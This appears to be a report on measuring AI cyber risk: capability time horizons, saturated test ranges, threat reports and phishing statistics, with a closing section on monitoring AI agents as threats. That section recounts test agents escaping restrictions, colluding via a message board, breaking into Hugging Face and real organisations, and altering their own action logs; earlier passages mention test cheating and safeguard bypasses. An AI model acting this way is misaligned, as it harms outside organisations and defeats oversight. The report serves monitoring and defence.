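Testers need a common scale to follow progress across many models. AISI and METR use the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. They measure length by the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

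AISI builds the trend in three stages. It assigns each task an expert completion time, which it measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It then works out from each model's successes and failures how long a task can be before the success rate falls below 80%. Finally, it fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models at each date. The slope gives a doubling time, and growth over any period is

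growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower trend would reach 45 minutes after a year and the faster one 94 minutes. A defender relying on the November estimate would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February one.

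The February estimate didn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering, which is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to AISI's tasks. But these checks cover only models and tasks that already existed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of AISI's trends, and in May AISI couldn't say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

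A growing horizon also weakens safety arguments that rest on what a model can't do. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* cites the example of METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which mainly argued that the model's 50% horizon, about 2 hours 40 minutes, was far too short for the dangerous tasks in question. If that horizon doubled every 4.2 months, a successor would pass ten hours in less than nine months. The argument may have been sound for that model, but applying it to each later model requires a new measurement.

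The measured horizon also depends on the scoring rules, especially when a model cheats, for example by finding the answer in the test's own files. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves 50 properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the tester discards those attempts. Under the first rule, this length is the model's 50% horizon, and under the other two the horizon is longer. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for testing whether a model can do the intended work. For a threat pathway, counting it as success may be more relevant, because an attacker doesn't care whether a shortcut was intended, provided that a similar shortcut would exist outside the test. Testers should publish the horizon under all three rules.

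### When a test runs out of room

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show how capable they are. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time within the token limit, and completed the sixth every time when the limit was removed.

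Six tasks are too few to determine a model's time horizon. A model that could reliably complete only 80% of all such tasks would have about a one-in-four chance of completing all six in the suite. And if a model's success rate never drops within the suite, testers can't tell at what task length beyond 12 hours it would. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* likewise notes that forecasts become unreliable once the newest results reach the limit of what the test can measure.

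Saturation also makes it harder to judge whether a model is unusually dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, some of whom pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair point on benchmarks where neither model is close to the maximum score, but equal scores near the maximum are weak evidence of equal ability.

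AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, *Zero Energy*, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI took five months to build it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt and in all 12 runs.

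The trend makes the speed of this failure less surprising. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' horizon slightly more than doubles during the five months it can take to build a test. Test builders therefore have to design tests for models much more capable than those available when they start.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits on the results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, lacked one standard Windows defence, and was smaller and simpler than most real networks. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, so the runs don't measure whether the models could have got in from outside. Mathur reports that AISI will correct this and test one starting point outside the network and one inside. In Infosecurity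 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation.

The test may also understate what the models can do. AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, which it describes as "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI didn't measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

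Step-level metrics are also difficult to apply to Zero Energy because AISI planted no route, so it couldn't list the steps in advance as it had for The Last Ones. The completion rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, and counting completed runs gave no warning of the change. On such a range, testers could instead record milestones that any successful attack must pass, such as gaining control of a first system, and report how far the failed runs got.

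Even after every run succeeds, testers can learn from what success costs.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The completion rates are the same, but the newer model needed about 60% less time and money. At the median prices, $10,000 would pay for 23 runs with GPT-6 Astra and 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra. As with cheaper phishing emails, the saving affects the number of attempts. (The five hours in several headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.)

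Testers can also make an old test harder by restricting the model. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, they succeed too often for a time horizon to be calculated. The resulting scores understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, so a warning system also needs a result without the limit.

After the best models have saturated a test, testers can also use it to track when cheaper and open-weight models reach the same level, which shows how widely the ability has spread. If they run the same tasks with safeguards switched on, the test can serve as a key control indicator even though it no longer works as a key risk indicator for the leading models. For those models, assessors should stop treating the saturated step as an obstacle and measure the next one, such as getting past an active security team.

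### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

AISI's results cover a few leading models at a time. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, runs the broader Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. When it launched in 2025, the platform covered four domains (cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control) and models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

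In each domain, Concordia gives a model a capability score based on benchmarks, which serves as a key risk indicator, and a safety score based on tests such as how often it refuses harmful requests, which serves as a key control indicator. Concordia combines the two into a Risk Index, which is higher for models that are more capable and less safe. It also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Identifying the frontier doesn't require deciding how much safety offsets a given amount of capability, but it produces a group of models instead of a ranking.

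An index's results can depend heavily on how it combines its parts. A simplified formula with invented scores, not Concordia's own, illustrates this by multiplying a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. A model that scores 90 for capability and refuses 95% of harmful requests gets 4.5. A weaker model that scores 40 and refuses 80% gets 8, so it appears riskier. If someone finds a way round both models' safeguards and their refusal rates drop to 50%, the indices become 45 and 20, and the stronger model appears riskier.

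One of the platform's main early findings was that the GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains. These low scores depend on the models' safeguards holding. DSIT reported in December 2025 that AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time it needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. An assessor should therefore look at the capability score separately, as a measure of the risk that would remain if the safeguards failed.

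Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest Risk Index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Only 40% of all the models scored above 80 on a test of how well they resisted 31 methods of bypassing safeguards.

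Later findings are more mixed. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced, with the first-quarter report, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A single index across the four domains would have hidden this difference. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

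A severalfold rise is far larger than the 17–50% rise of the year before. It could reflect a real jump in ability, which would fit AISI's results from the same months. But a new version of a platform can also change the scores by using different tests or a different formula. Rescoring old models under the new version would separate the effect of these changes from a real gain in ability, as with a repaired benchmark.

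Broad coverage also reduces accuracy. The best Cybench score in Concordia's 2025 report was 40%, while Murray and colleagues gave 55% for October of that year. The higher score may reflect newer models or stronger elicitation. The platform's scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models that Concordia tested in the same way than for estimating any model's maximum capability.

Concordia also works with developers whose products such a platform might assess. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) jointly for Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A monitor may learn a great deal from such work, and it is not evidence of bias, but it is a good reason to publish the tests and settings behind each score so that someone with no ties to the developer can repeat the tests.

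## How attackers' methods and outside conditions change the risk

The risk from an AI model can rise while every test of the model still gives the same score. In the phishing example, AI-written emails raised the expected number of major losses to 5.4 a year. If the criminals use the same model to send twice as many emails, losses double:

20,000 × 0.10 × 0.54 × 0.01 = 10.8 major losses a year

The firms can respond with a filter that lets through 3% of the emails instead of 10%:

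20,000 × 0.03 × 0.54 × 0.01 = 3.2 major losses a year

The new volume and filter rate are invented. Losses are now lower than before the volume doubled. They also depend on how soon the firms install the filter and how many of them do. If all the firms install it halfway through the year, or if only half of them install it, losses come to about 7.0. In the second case, if the criminals aimed every email at the unprotected firms, losses would return to 10.8.

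Campos and colleagues want AI developers to monitor external key risk indicators, which track changes outside the model, such as growing criminal use of language models or better tools to use with them. Developers can see only some of these changes, so other organisations have to measure the rest.

### Two attacks from 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal had stolen their data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to The Hacker News (2025), the criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000.

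Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025 and called the group behind it GTG-1002. The comparison below draws mainly on the account by Jackson and colleagues.

| | Extortion campaign | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal | A state-sponsored group |
| Aim | Money | Espionage |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations | Included government agencies and technology companies |
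| Where AI helped | From scanning for targets to writing ransom notes | From finding vulnerabilities to taking data |
| Human role | Heavy involvement in directing the attack | AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work |

Accounts of the extortion case differ on how skilled the criminal was. Jackson and colleagues describe someone with limited technical skills. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, used the case to illustrate how one sophisticated person can now do the work of a sophisticated team. The difference matters for forecasting because AI help for unskilled people increases the number of attackers, while help for skilled people mainly increases the number of attacks each one carries out.

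The accounts also differ on the human role. Klein said Claude was carrying out the operation "end-to-end", whereas Jackson and colleagues stress human direction. Both could be right, since a person can choose the victims and set the terms while an AI agent does every step in between. But two analysts rating the case's "degree of autonomy" could easily give opposite scores.

Two cases are too few to confirm Jackson and colleagues' view that AI evolved in less than a year from assisting individuals to conducting attacks itself. The attackers had very different resources, which could explain the difference in autonomy just as well as the passage of time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which disclosed the extortion campaign, also describes a Chinese attacker who used Claude across nearly all the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK.

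The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and some security researchers doubted its account of the campaign. They objected that Anthropic had not published technical traces for other defenders to check, such as the addresses the attackers used. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to verify its results. The figure could still be right, but it would be unwise to treat it as a measurement in a risk model before someone outside the company has examined the logs.

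The meaning of the percentage also depends on what it is a share of. If it is a share of working time, people do 20% of the work at the lower figure and 10% at the higher one. The same team could run five or ten times as many operations as it could without AI, so this narrow range covers a twofold difference in the number of attacks. If it is a share of commands, it is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because an AI agent may issue thousands of quick commands while people spend days choosing targets and checking results.

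### Metrics for attackers' behaviour

Analysts can learn more from such cases by recording the same few facts about each one. These metrics are designed for attacks by humans, so incidents that AI agents cause on their own need different metrics.

| Metric | Who could measure it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Attack stages in which the attacker used AI | AI developers, from their logs; incident responders, from traces on victims' systems | Each case, with a quarterly summary |
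| Human interventions per operation | AI developers, from their logs | Each case, with a quarterly summary |
| Attackers' skill without AI | AI developers and police | Each case, with a yearly summary |
| Price and availability of criminal AI services | Police and security companies that watch criminal markets | Monthly |

The number of attack stages at which attackers use AI shows how widely they use it, but the count also depends on what evidence the observer can see. Jackson and colleagues compare two reports from Google. In August 2023, its security company Mandiant found that attackers were using generative AI in very limited ways, such as making profile photos for fake accounts. In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group listed uses at many stages, including reconnaissance, phishing, moving through networks and stealing data. Attackers had probably expanded their use of AI,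 but the first report was a broad survey of attacks and the second covered only the use of Gemini, Google's own model. A company that can read what attackers ask its model will notice uses that leave no trace on a victim's computer, such as a question about a target's staff. To measure the change properly, Google would have to compare two periods using the same kind of evidence.

Human interventions per operation are more useful than a percentage, because human attention limits how many attacks a group can run. For example, an operator who can make 60 decisions a day can run three operations a day if each needs 20 decisions, or 12 if each needs five. The analyst should count an intervention only if the operation would have stopped or failed without it. Otherwise, an attacker who chooses to supervise the agent closely would seem to need it less than one who leaves it alone.

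Skill is harder to measure, because the analyst has to judge what the person could have done without AI. The best evidence is the person's earlier attacks, and their questions to the model may also help. Even a small effect can matter if it applies to a large group. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 amateurs and 50 skilled criminals, an AI system that brought 5% of the amateurs up to the skilled level would double the number of skilled attackers. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest studying how much AI helps people at each level of expertise, to estimate how many would move up.

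Some criminals benefit from AI without using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had generated. A count of people who misuse Claude would include this seller but none of the buyers. This is a good reason to watch criminal markets too, although prices there are ambiguous. A falling price may mean that sellers can produce the service more easily or that few criminals want it. If sales rise as the price falls, easier supply is more likely.

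Analysts should also record the price per success. A service that charges $200 for ten attempts, four of which work, costs $50 per success. If a rival charges $300 for ten attempts and nine work, each success costs about $33. An analyst who recorded only the advertised prices would think attacks had become more expensive.

### What threat reports leave out

A company can report only the attacks that it detects and chooses to publish:

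published cases = actual cases × share visible to the company × share detected × share published

Suppose attackers run 200 operations a year with a company's model, and the company detects 10% of them and publishes half of those. Its reports would describe ten cases. If the company then raised its detection rate to 30%, its reports would describe 30 cases, even though the number of attacks hadn't changed. Now suppose the detection rate stays at 10%, but attackers double their operations to 400 and run half of them on open-weight models that nobody monitors. The company's model would still be used in 200 operations, so its reports would still describe ten cases despite the doubling in attacks.

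Companies also introduce bias when they choose which cases to publish. They may prefer striking cases that they stopped to dull or embarrassing ones. It would help if each report gave the number of accounts investigated, the number banned and how the company chose which cases to describe. A company that improves its detector could also run the new version on stored logs from the previous year, to see how much of an increase in detected cases comes from better detection.

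Two independent sources can give a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Biologists use the method to estimate animal populations. If an AI developer identifies 40 operations, incident responders identify 50, and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200

The developer found ten of the responders' 50 cases, or 20%, so its 40 cases should be about 20% of the total. (These numbers are invented too.) This estimate of the total will be too low if the most careful attackers evade both groups, which seems likely. The two groups would also have to share enough detail to recognise the same operation, and victims may object to that.

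Threat reports from 2026 show how much an attack's visibility depends on who is observing it. Microsoft (2026) describes an automated campaign of business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The campaign reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. At an average of 1.6 users per organisation, a typical organisation would have seen one or two odd emails, and only a company that handles email for many organisations could have seen a campaign. The speed is a useful measurement, but it isn't evidence of AI, since criminals were automating mass emails long before language models existed.

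Incident responders see attacks after someone has got in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers got in by phishing in just over half of the incidents that Cisco Talos investigated in its latest quarter, up from a third in the quarter before. The share may have risen because more phishing succeeded or because fewer incidents began in other ways. For example, if phishing had caused 10 of 30 incidents in one quarter and 10 of 19 in the next, its share would have risen from a third to just over half, although the number of phishing incidents stayed the same. Responders should therefore publish the number of incidents along with the percentages.

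### Why a count of phishing attacks can't be credited to AI

Jackson and colleagues cite phishing counts of 274,681 for the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 for the same quarter of 2025. Both counts come from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, but they measure different things.

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2020* (2020) gives 146,994 phishing websites for the quarter. The figure of 274,681 equals that number plus the monthly counts of reported phishing email campaigns, which total 127,687. The 2025 figure counts only websites. APWG also changed how it counts websites in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2020* (2020), which gives 571,764 for the next quarter. Joining the old series to the new one would make phishing appear to almost quadruple in three months.

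Later reports contain a consistent series. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2022* (2022) gives between 68,000 and 94,000 attacks a month in early 2020, or roughly 200,000 to 280,000 a quarter. The claim of at least a fourfold rise by 2025 is therefore about right, even though its starting figure was wrong. The timing of the rise makes AI an unlikely cause.

| Quarter | Attacks recorded by APWG |
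|---|---|
| July–September 2020 | 571,764 |
| April–June 2022 | 1,097,811 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| October–December 2025 | 853,244 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

Nearly all the growth in the number of phishing attacks came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The count for the second quarter of 2026 was 2.6% lower than for the same quarter of 2022. APWG (2026) reports that the yearly totals were also almost flat, at 3.76 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025.

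APWG's count of phishing websites also can't rule out an effect from AI. AI could make the emails that lead to a site more convincing without adding any sites. Better defences might have offset an increase caused by AI. The count also misses criminals who switch to phone calls or text messages. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), one member company reports that phishing by phone call rose 20% in a quarter and phishing by text message rose 40%.

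Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. The number of email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951. APWG notes that some email systems treat forwarded phishing emails as harmful and block people from sending them to it, so better filtering can reduce the evidence of phishing.

Totals also depend on who is counting. APWG recorded a 10% rise in attacks between the first and second quarters of 2026. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* page shows that the reports the center collected rose 43% between February–April and May–July. The two figures can both be right, because the periods differ by a month and reports aren't the same as attacks, but a firm would set a different budget depending on which one it used.

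A single group can also raise or lower the total number of attacks counted. Fortra, a security company that contributes to APWG's reports, saw 88% more attempts at fraudulent wire transfers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. Much of the increase came from one gang, Scripted Sparrow. If police arrested its members, the count might fall sharply even if AI capabilities stayed the same.

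To isolate AI's effect, analysts need to compare attacks that AI should make much easier with attacks that it should make only slightly easier, such as fraud in different languages. Jackson and colleagues cite the view that generative AI probably contributed to the worldwide rise in business email compromise because it can reproduce a region's tone as well as its grammar. If so, fraud should have grown faster in languages that few fraudsters speak. In an invented example, fraudulent emails triple in Japanese and rise by half in English over the same period. Japanese fraud is then at twice the level that the English trend would predict (3 ÷ 1.5). This would be fairly good evidence that AI had an effect, provided that nothing else, such as a new gang in Japan, explained the difference.

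### Cheaper and more widely available models

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides the ways society can prepare for an AI capability into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against targeted phishing, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff and restrict access to sensitive files (defence), or keep false documents on its servers so that a thief can't trust what they steal (remedy). In the running example, avoidance would reduce the number of attempts from 10,000, and defence would reduce the probabilities. Remedy would reduce the harm from each loss, which a count of losses doesn't measure.

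Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on AI models themselves will become less effective as more people can build or copy them. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At that rate the cost halves about every seven months, though one company's claim is not enough to rely on. They also cite a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had used more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024.

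The *open-weight lag* measures how quickly an ability spreads beyond its developer's control. It is the time between the first closed model to reach a given level of ability and the first open-weight model to match it. Suppose a closed model first writes expert-level phishing emails in January and an open-weight model does so in July. For six months, the closed model's developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. After that, criminals can run the open-weight model on their own computers, where no developer can see what they do with it.

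Defenders can therefore use the lag to set a rough deadline. If the firms need eight months to introduce safer logins and the lag is six months, they have to start two months before any closed model has the ability, so they can't wait for the first alarming test result.

Whenever a developer releases a strong open-weight model, Epoch AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or Concordia AI could measure how many months it lags behind the leading model. They would need to give both models the same tools and token limit. They would also need to publish a separate lag for each important step, because an average over many benchmarks could hide the fact that a model trailing in mathematics has already caught up in persuasive writing. The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated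 in February 2026, a model six months behind could handle tasks about 40% as long as the leading model can.

Falling prices affect some attacks much more than others. The automated system in the 2024 phishing trial researched a person and wrote an email for about four cents, or $400 for 10,000 emails. Halving that would save criminals $200, which is trivial compared with the proceeds of one major loss. Price matters more for long intrusions. A successful run on AISI's hardest simulation cost a median of $168 with the newest model, and an attacker with a fixed budget could run twice as many if the price halved. Testers should record the cost per completed attack separately for each pathway, perhaps every quarter.

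### Filters, updates and containment

The firms and their suppliers can measure defensive conditions more directly.

| Condition | Useful measurement | Who could measure it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | Share of planted phishing emails that arrive, and share of legitimate emails blocked | Firms and email providers | Monthly |
| Time to patch | Median days to install an update, and share of devices overdue | Firms, with industry totals from insurers or agencies | Monthly |
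| Time to contain | Share of intrusions stopped within a set number of hours | Incident responders, and firms through drills | Quarterly |

Planted emails make it possible to estimate the share of emails a filter lets through without knowing how many real ones slipped past. With 200 planted emails, a filter that lets through 10% would deliver about 20 and one that lets through 3% would deliver about six, a large enough difference to notice.

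However, attackers adapt to the filter. Fortra noticed more two-step phishing, in which the first email looks like an ordinary business inquiry and only people who reply receive a link. Suppose 40% of these inquiries pass the filter, the second message always arrives, and 54% of the people who receive it act on it. Against the old filter, which lets through 10% of direct phishing emails, the two-step method works better than direct phishing only if more than 25% of recipients reply (0.10 ÷ 0.40). Against the new filter, which lets through 3%, it works better if more than 7.5% reply (0.03 ÷ 0.40). The new filter therefore makes two-step phishing more attractive, but a test that plants only the old kind of email would miss this because the pass rate would still be 3%. The firms should add new kinds of email to the test as attackers invent them.

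*Time to patch* is the time a firm takes to install an update that fixes a known flaw. It matters only relative to how fast attackers move. If a firm takes 30 days and attackers usually need 40 days to start exploiting a newly announced flaw, the firm is normally safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days, the firm is exposed for 20 days per flaw, even though it patches as fast as before. The firm should therefore track the gap between the two times. A good median can also hide a few neglected machines. If a firm with 1,000 devices updates 95% of them within a week, attackers can still target the other 50.

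For intrusions, Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the mean time to contain an attack with the speed of the best AI automation. The comparison is sensible, but one slow response can distort the mean. A firm that contains four intrusions in two hours each and a fifth in 112 hours has a mean of 24 hours. If the attackers needed 15 hours, roughly the median time for the newest model on AISI's hardest simulation, the firm would have stopped four of the five despite its longer mean. The share of intrusions contained within 15 hours is more informative, and the firm can lower the limit as attacks get faster.

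### AI on the defenders' side

AI can improve these conditions too. In the study that produced the 54% click rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also detected 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. This one test is too little evidence for Jackson and colleagues' conclusion that defensive AI becomes "overwhelmingly effective at scale", especially since the model may have seen some of the emails in training.

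The absence of false alarms in a small test is also weak evidence that they will be rare in use. If a filter flags none of 100 legitimate emails, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a firm that receives 20,000 legitimate emails a day might lose 600 of them, and its staff would soon demand a looser filter.

Jackson and colleagues also cite filters with up to 98.9% accuracy, though attackers can still design emails to fool them. Accuracy is a poor measure when phishing is rare. If 1% of emails are phishing, a filter that blocks nothing is 99% accurate. Buyers should instead ask what share of phishing emails the filter misses, what share of legitimate emails it blocks, and how much worse it does on personalised emails.

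AI developers can screen requests before their models answer them. One tool that Jackson and colleagues describe recognised 94% of prompts for phishing emails and 96% of prompts for phishing websites. But a criminal can keep rewording the request. If each new prompt for an email has an independent 6% chance of getting through, ten tries give a 46% chance that at least one does. The criminal can then send the resulting email to thousands of people. Banning accounts after a few blocked requests would make repeated attempts harder.

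Defenders have an advantage because they can examine every email, while each criminal sees only their own results. But defenders have to buy, install and maintain the new tools, and Jackson and colleagues note that many AI countermeasures need a lot of resources. A large email provider can spread that cost over millions of customers, unlike a small firm that runs its own mail server. Surveys of how many firms have adopted a defence should therefore report small firms separately.

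The firms can estimate the net effect by testing the same AI model as both a writer of phishing emails and a filter. If the model raises the share of recipients who act to 54% and lowers the share of emails that arrive to 3%, the original volume of 10,000 attempts would lead to 1.6 major losses a year, compared with 1.2 before AI. To bring losses back to 1.2 a year, the filter would have to let through no more than 2.2% of the emails, or 1.1% if the criminals also doubled their volume.

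## Warning signs when the AI system itself is the threat

An AI agent, a model that works through long tasks by running programs and using online services, can break into a company without anyone asking it to, whereas a phishing campaign needs a criminal who decides to run it. The pathway for this threat has four steps: the agent departs from its instructions, gains access that nobody gave it, goes unnoticed, and resists correction. Damage can begin at the second step, but people can usually limit it if they notice in time and can still stop the agent.

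This pathway is easier to monitor than a criminal's in one respect, because the developer runs the agent and can record what it does, often including the reasoning it writes as it works. But the record helps only if someone checks it in time. In 2026, two leading developers learned of break-ins by their own agents days or months late.

### Ability, tendency and opportunity

Three nodes determine whether an agent completes the first two steps. *Ability* is whether the agent could get in if it tried, which a developer can measure with hacking tests. *Tendency* is how often it tries, which a developer can measure by staging harmless temptations and counting how often agents give in. *Opportunity* is whether the agent's surroundings leave a way in, such as an internet connection that should have been closed, which can be measured by checking the developer's systems for gaps.

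Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that a developer runs 100,000 agents a month. For 1% of them there is a gap in the surroundings, 2% of those agents try to use it, and 10% of the tries succeed:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 break-ins a month

If a new model succeeds in half its attempts, the number rises to 10, even though the model is no more likely to try. If the developer then closes nine-tenths of the gaps, the number falls to 1. The nodes also affect one another. Greater ability can create opportunity, because a very capable agent can find gaps that nobody knew about.

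### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises without access to the internet or to one another. They bypassed both restrictions and began looking for help on other companies' systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their task. These counts are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

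METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercises were scored. Most of them already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and the last column shows the number of days until the agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

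| Date | Sign | Response | Days of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't learn how significant this was | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage that agents had caused | Staff found that agents had taken over a shared service, and shut it down; tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

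The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about activity in their own network, and the next day they connected the two cases. OpenAI therefore took eight days after the break-in to notice anything, and nine to realise that its agents might be involved. It stopped the tests, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the main model behind the attack.

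The agents completed the first three steps of the pathway and came partway to the fourth. They researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind, which shows that ending a run doesn't necessarily undo what the agent did.

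OpenAI also found two useful measures of tendency, though only afterwards. Attempts to probe the limits of the test environment and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Plotting those rates at the time would have shown the rise. The exercises that agents discussed on the message board were mostly ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) but 93% of those discussed. Counting the agents stuck on tasks they can't solve would be a simple early-warning metric.

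OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is plausible but may be too favourable, because the company has since refined its monitoring with what it learned from this incident.

### Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Claude needed only basic techniques to break in.

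| Model | How far it got | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | No known intervention |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into one company | The public software registry removed the package after about an hour |
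| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, so at least one went unnoticed for 12 weeks or more. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. Yet Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look. The evidence was already in its records, so regularly reviewing test transcripts is an obvious metric to adopt.

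AISI has recorded a smaller set of cases, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8% of runs, with a plausible range of about 5% to 14%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 16%, which overstates how many runs went wrong because some runs had more than one action. Neither percentage measures how far the actions got or how quickly anyone noticed them.

### Indicators and indications

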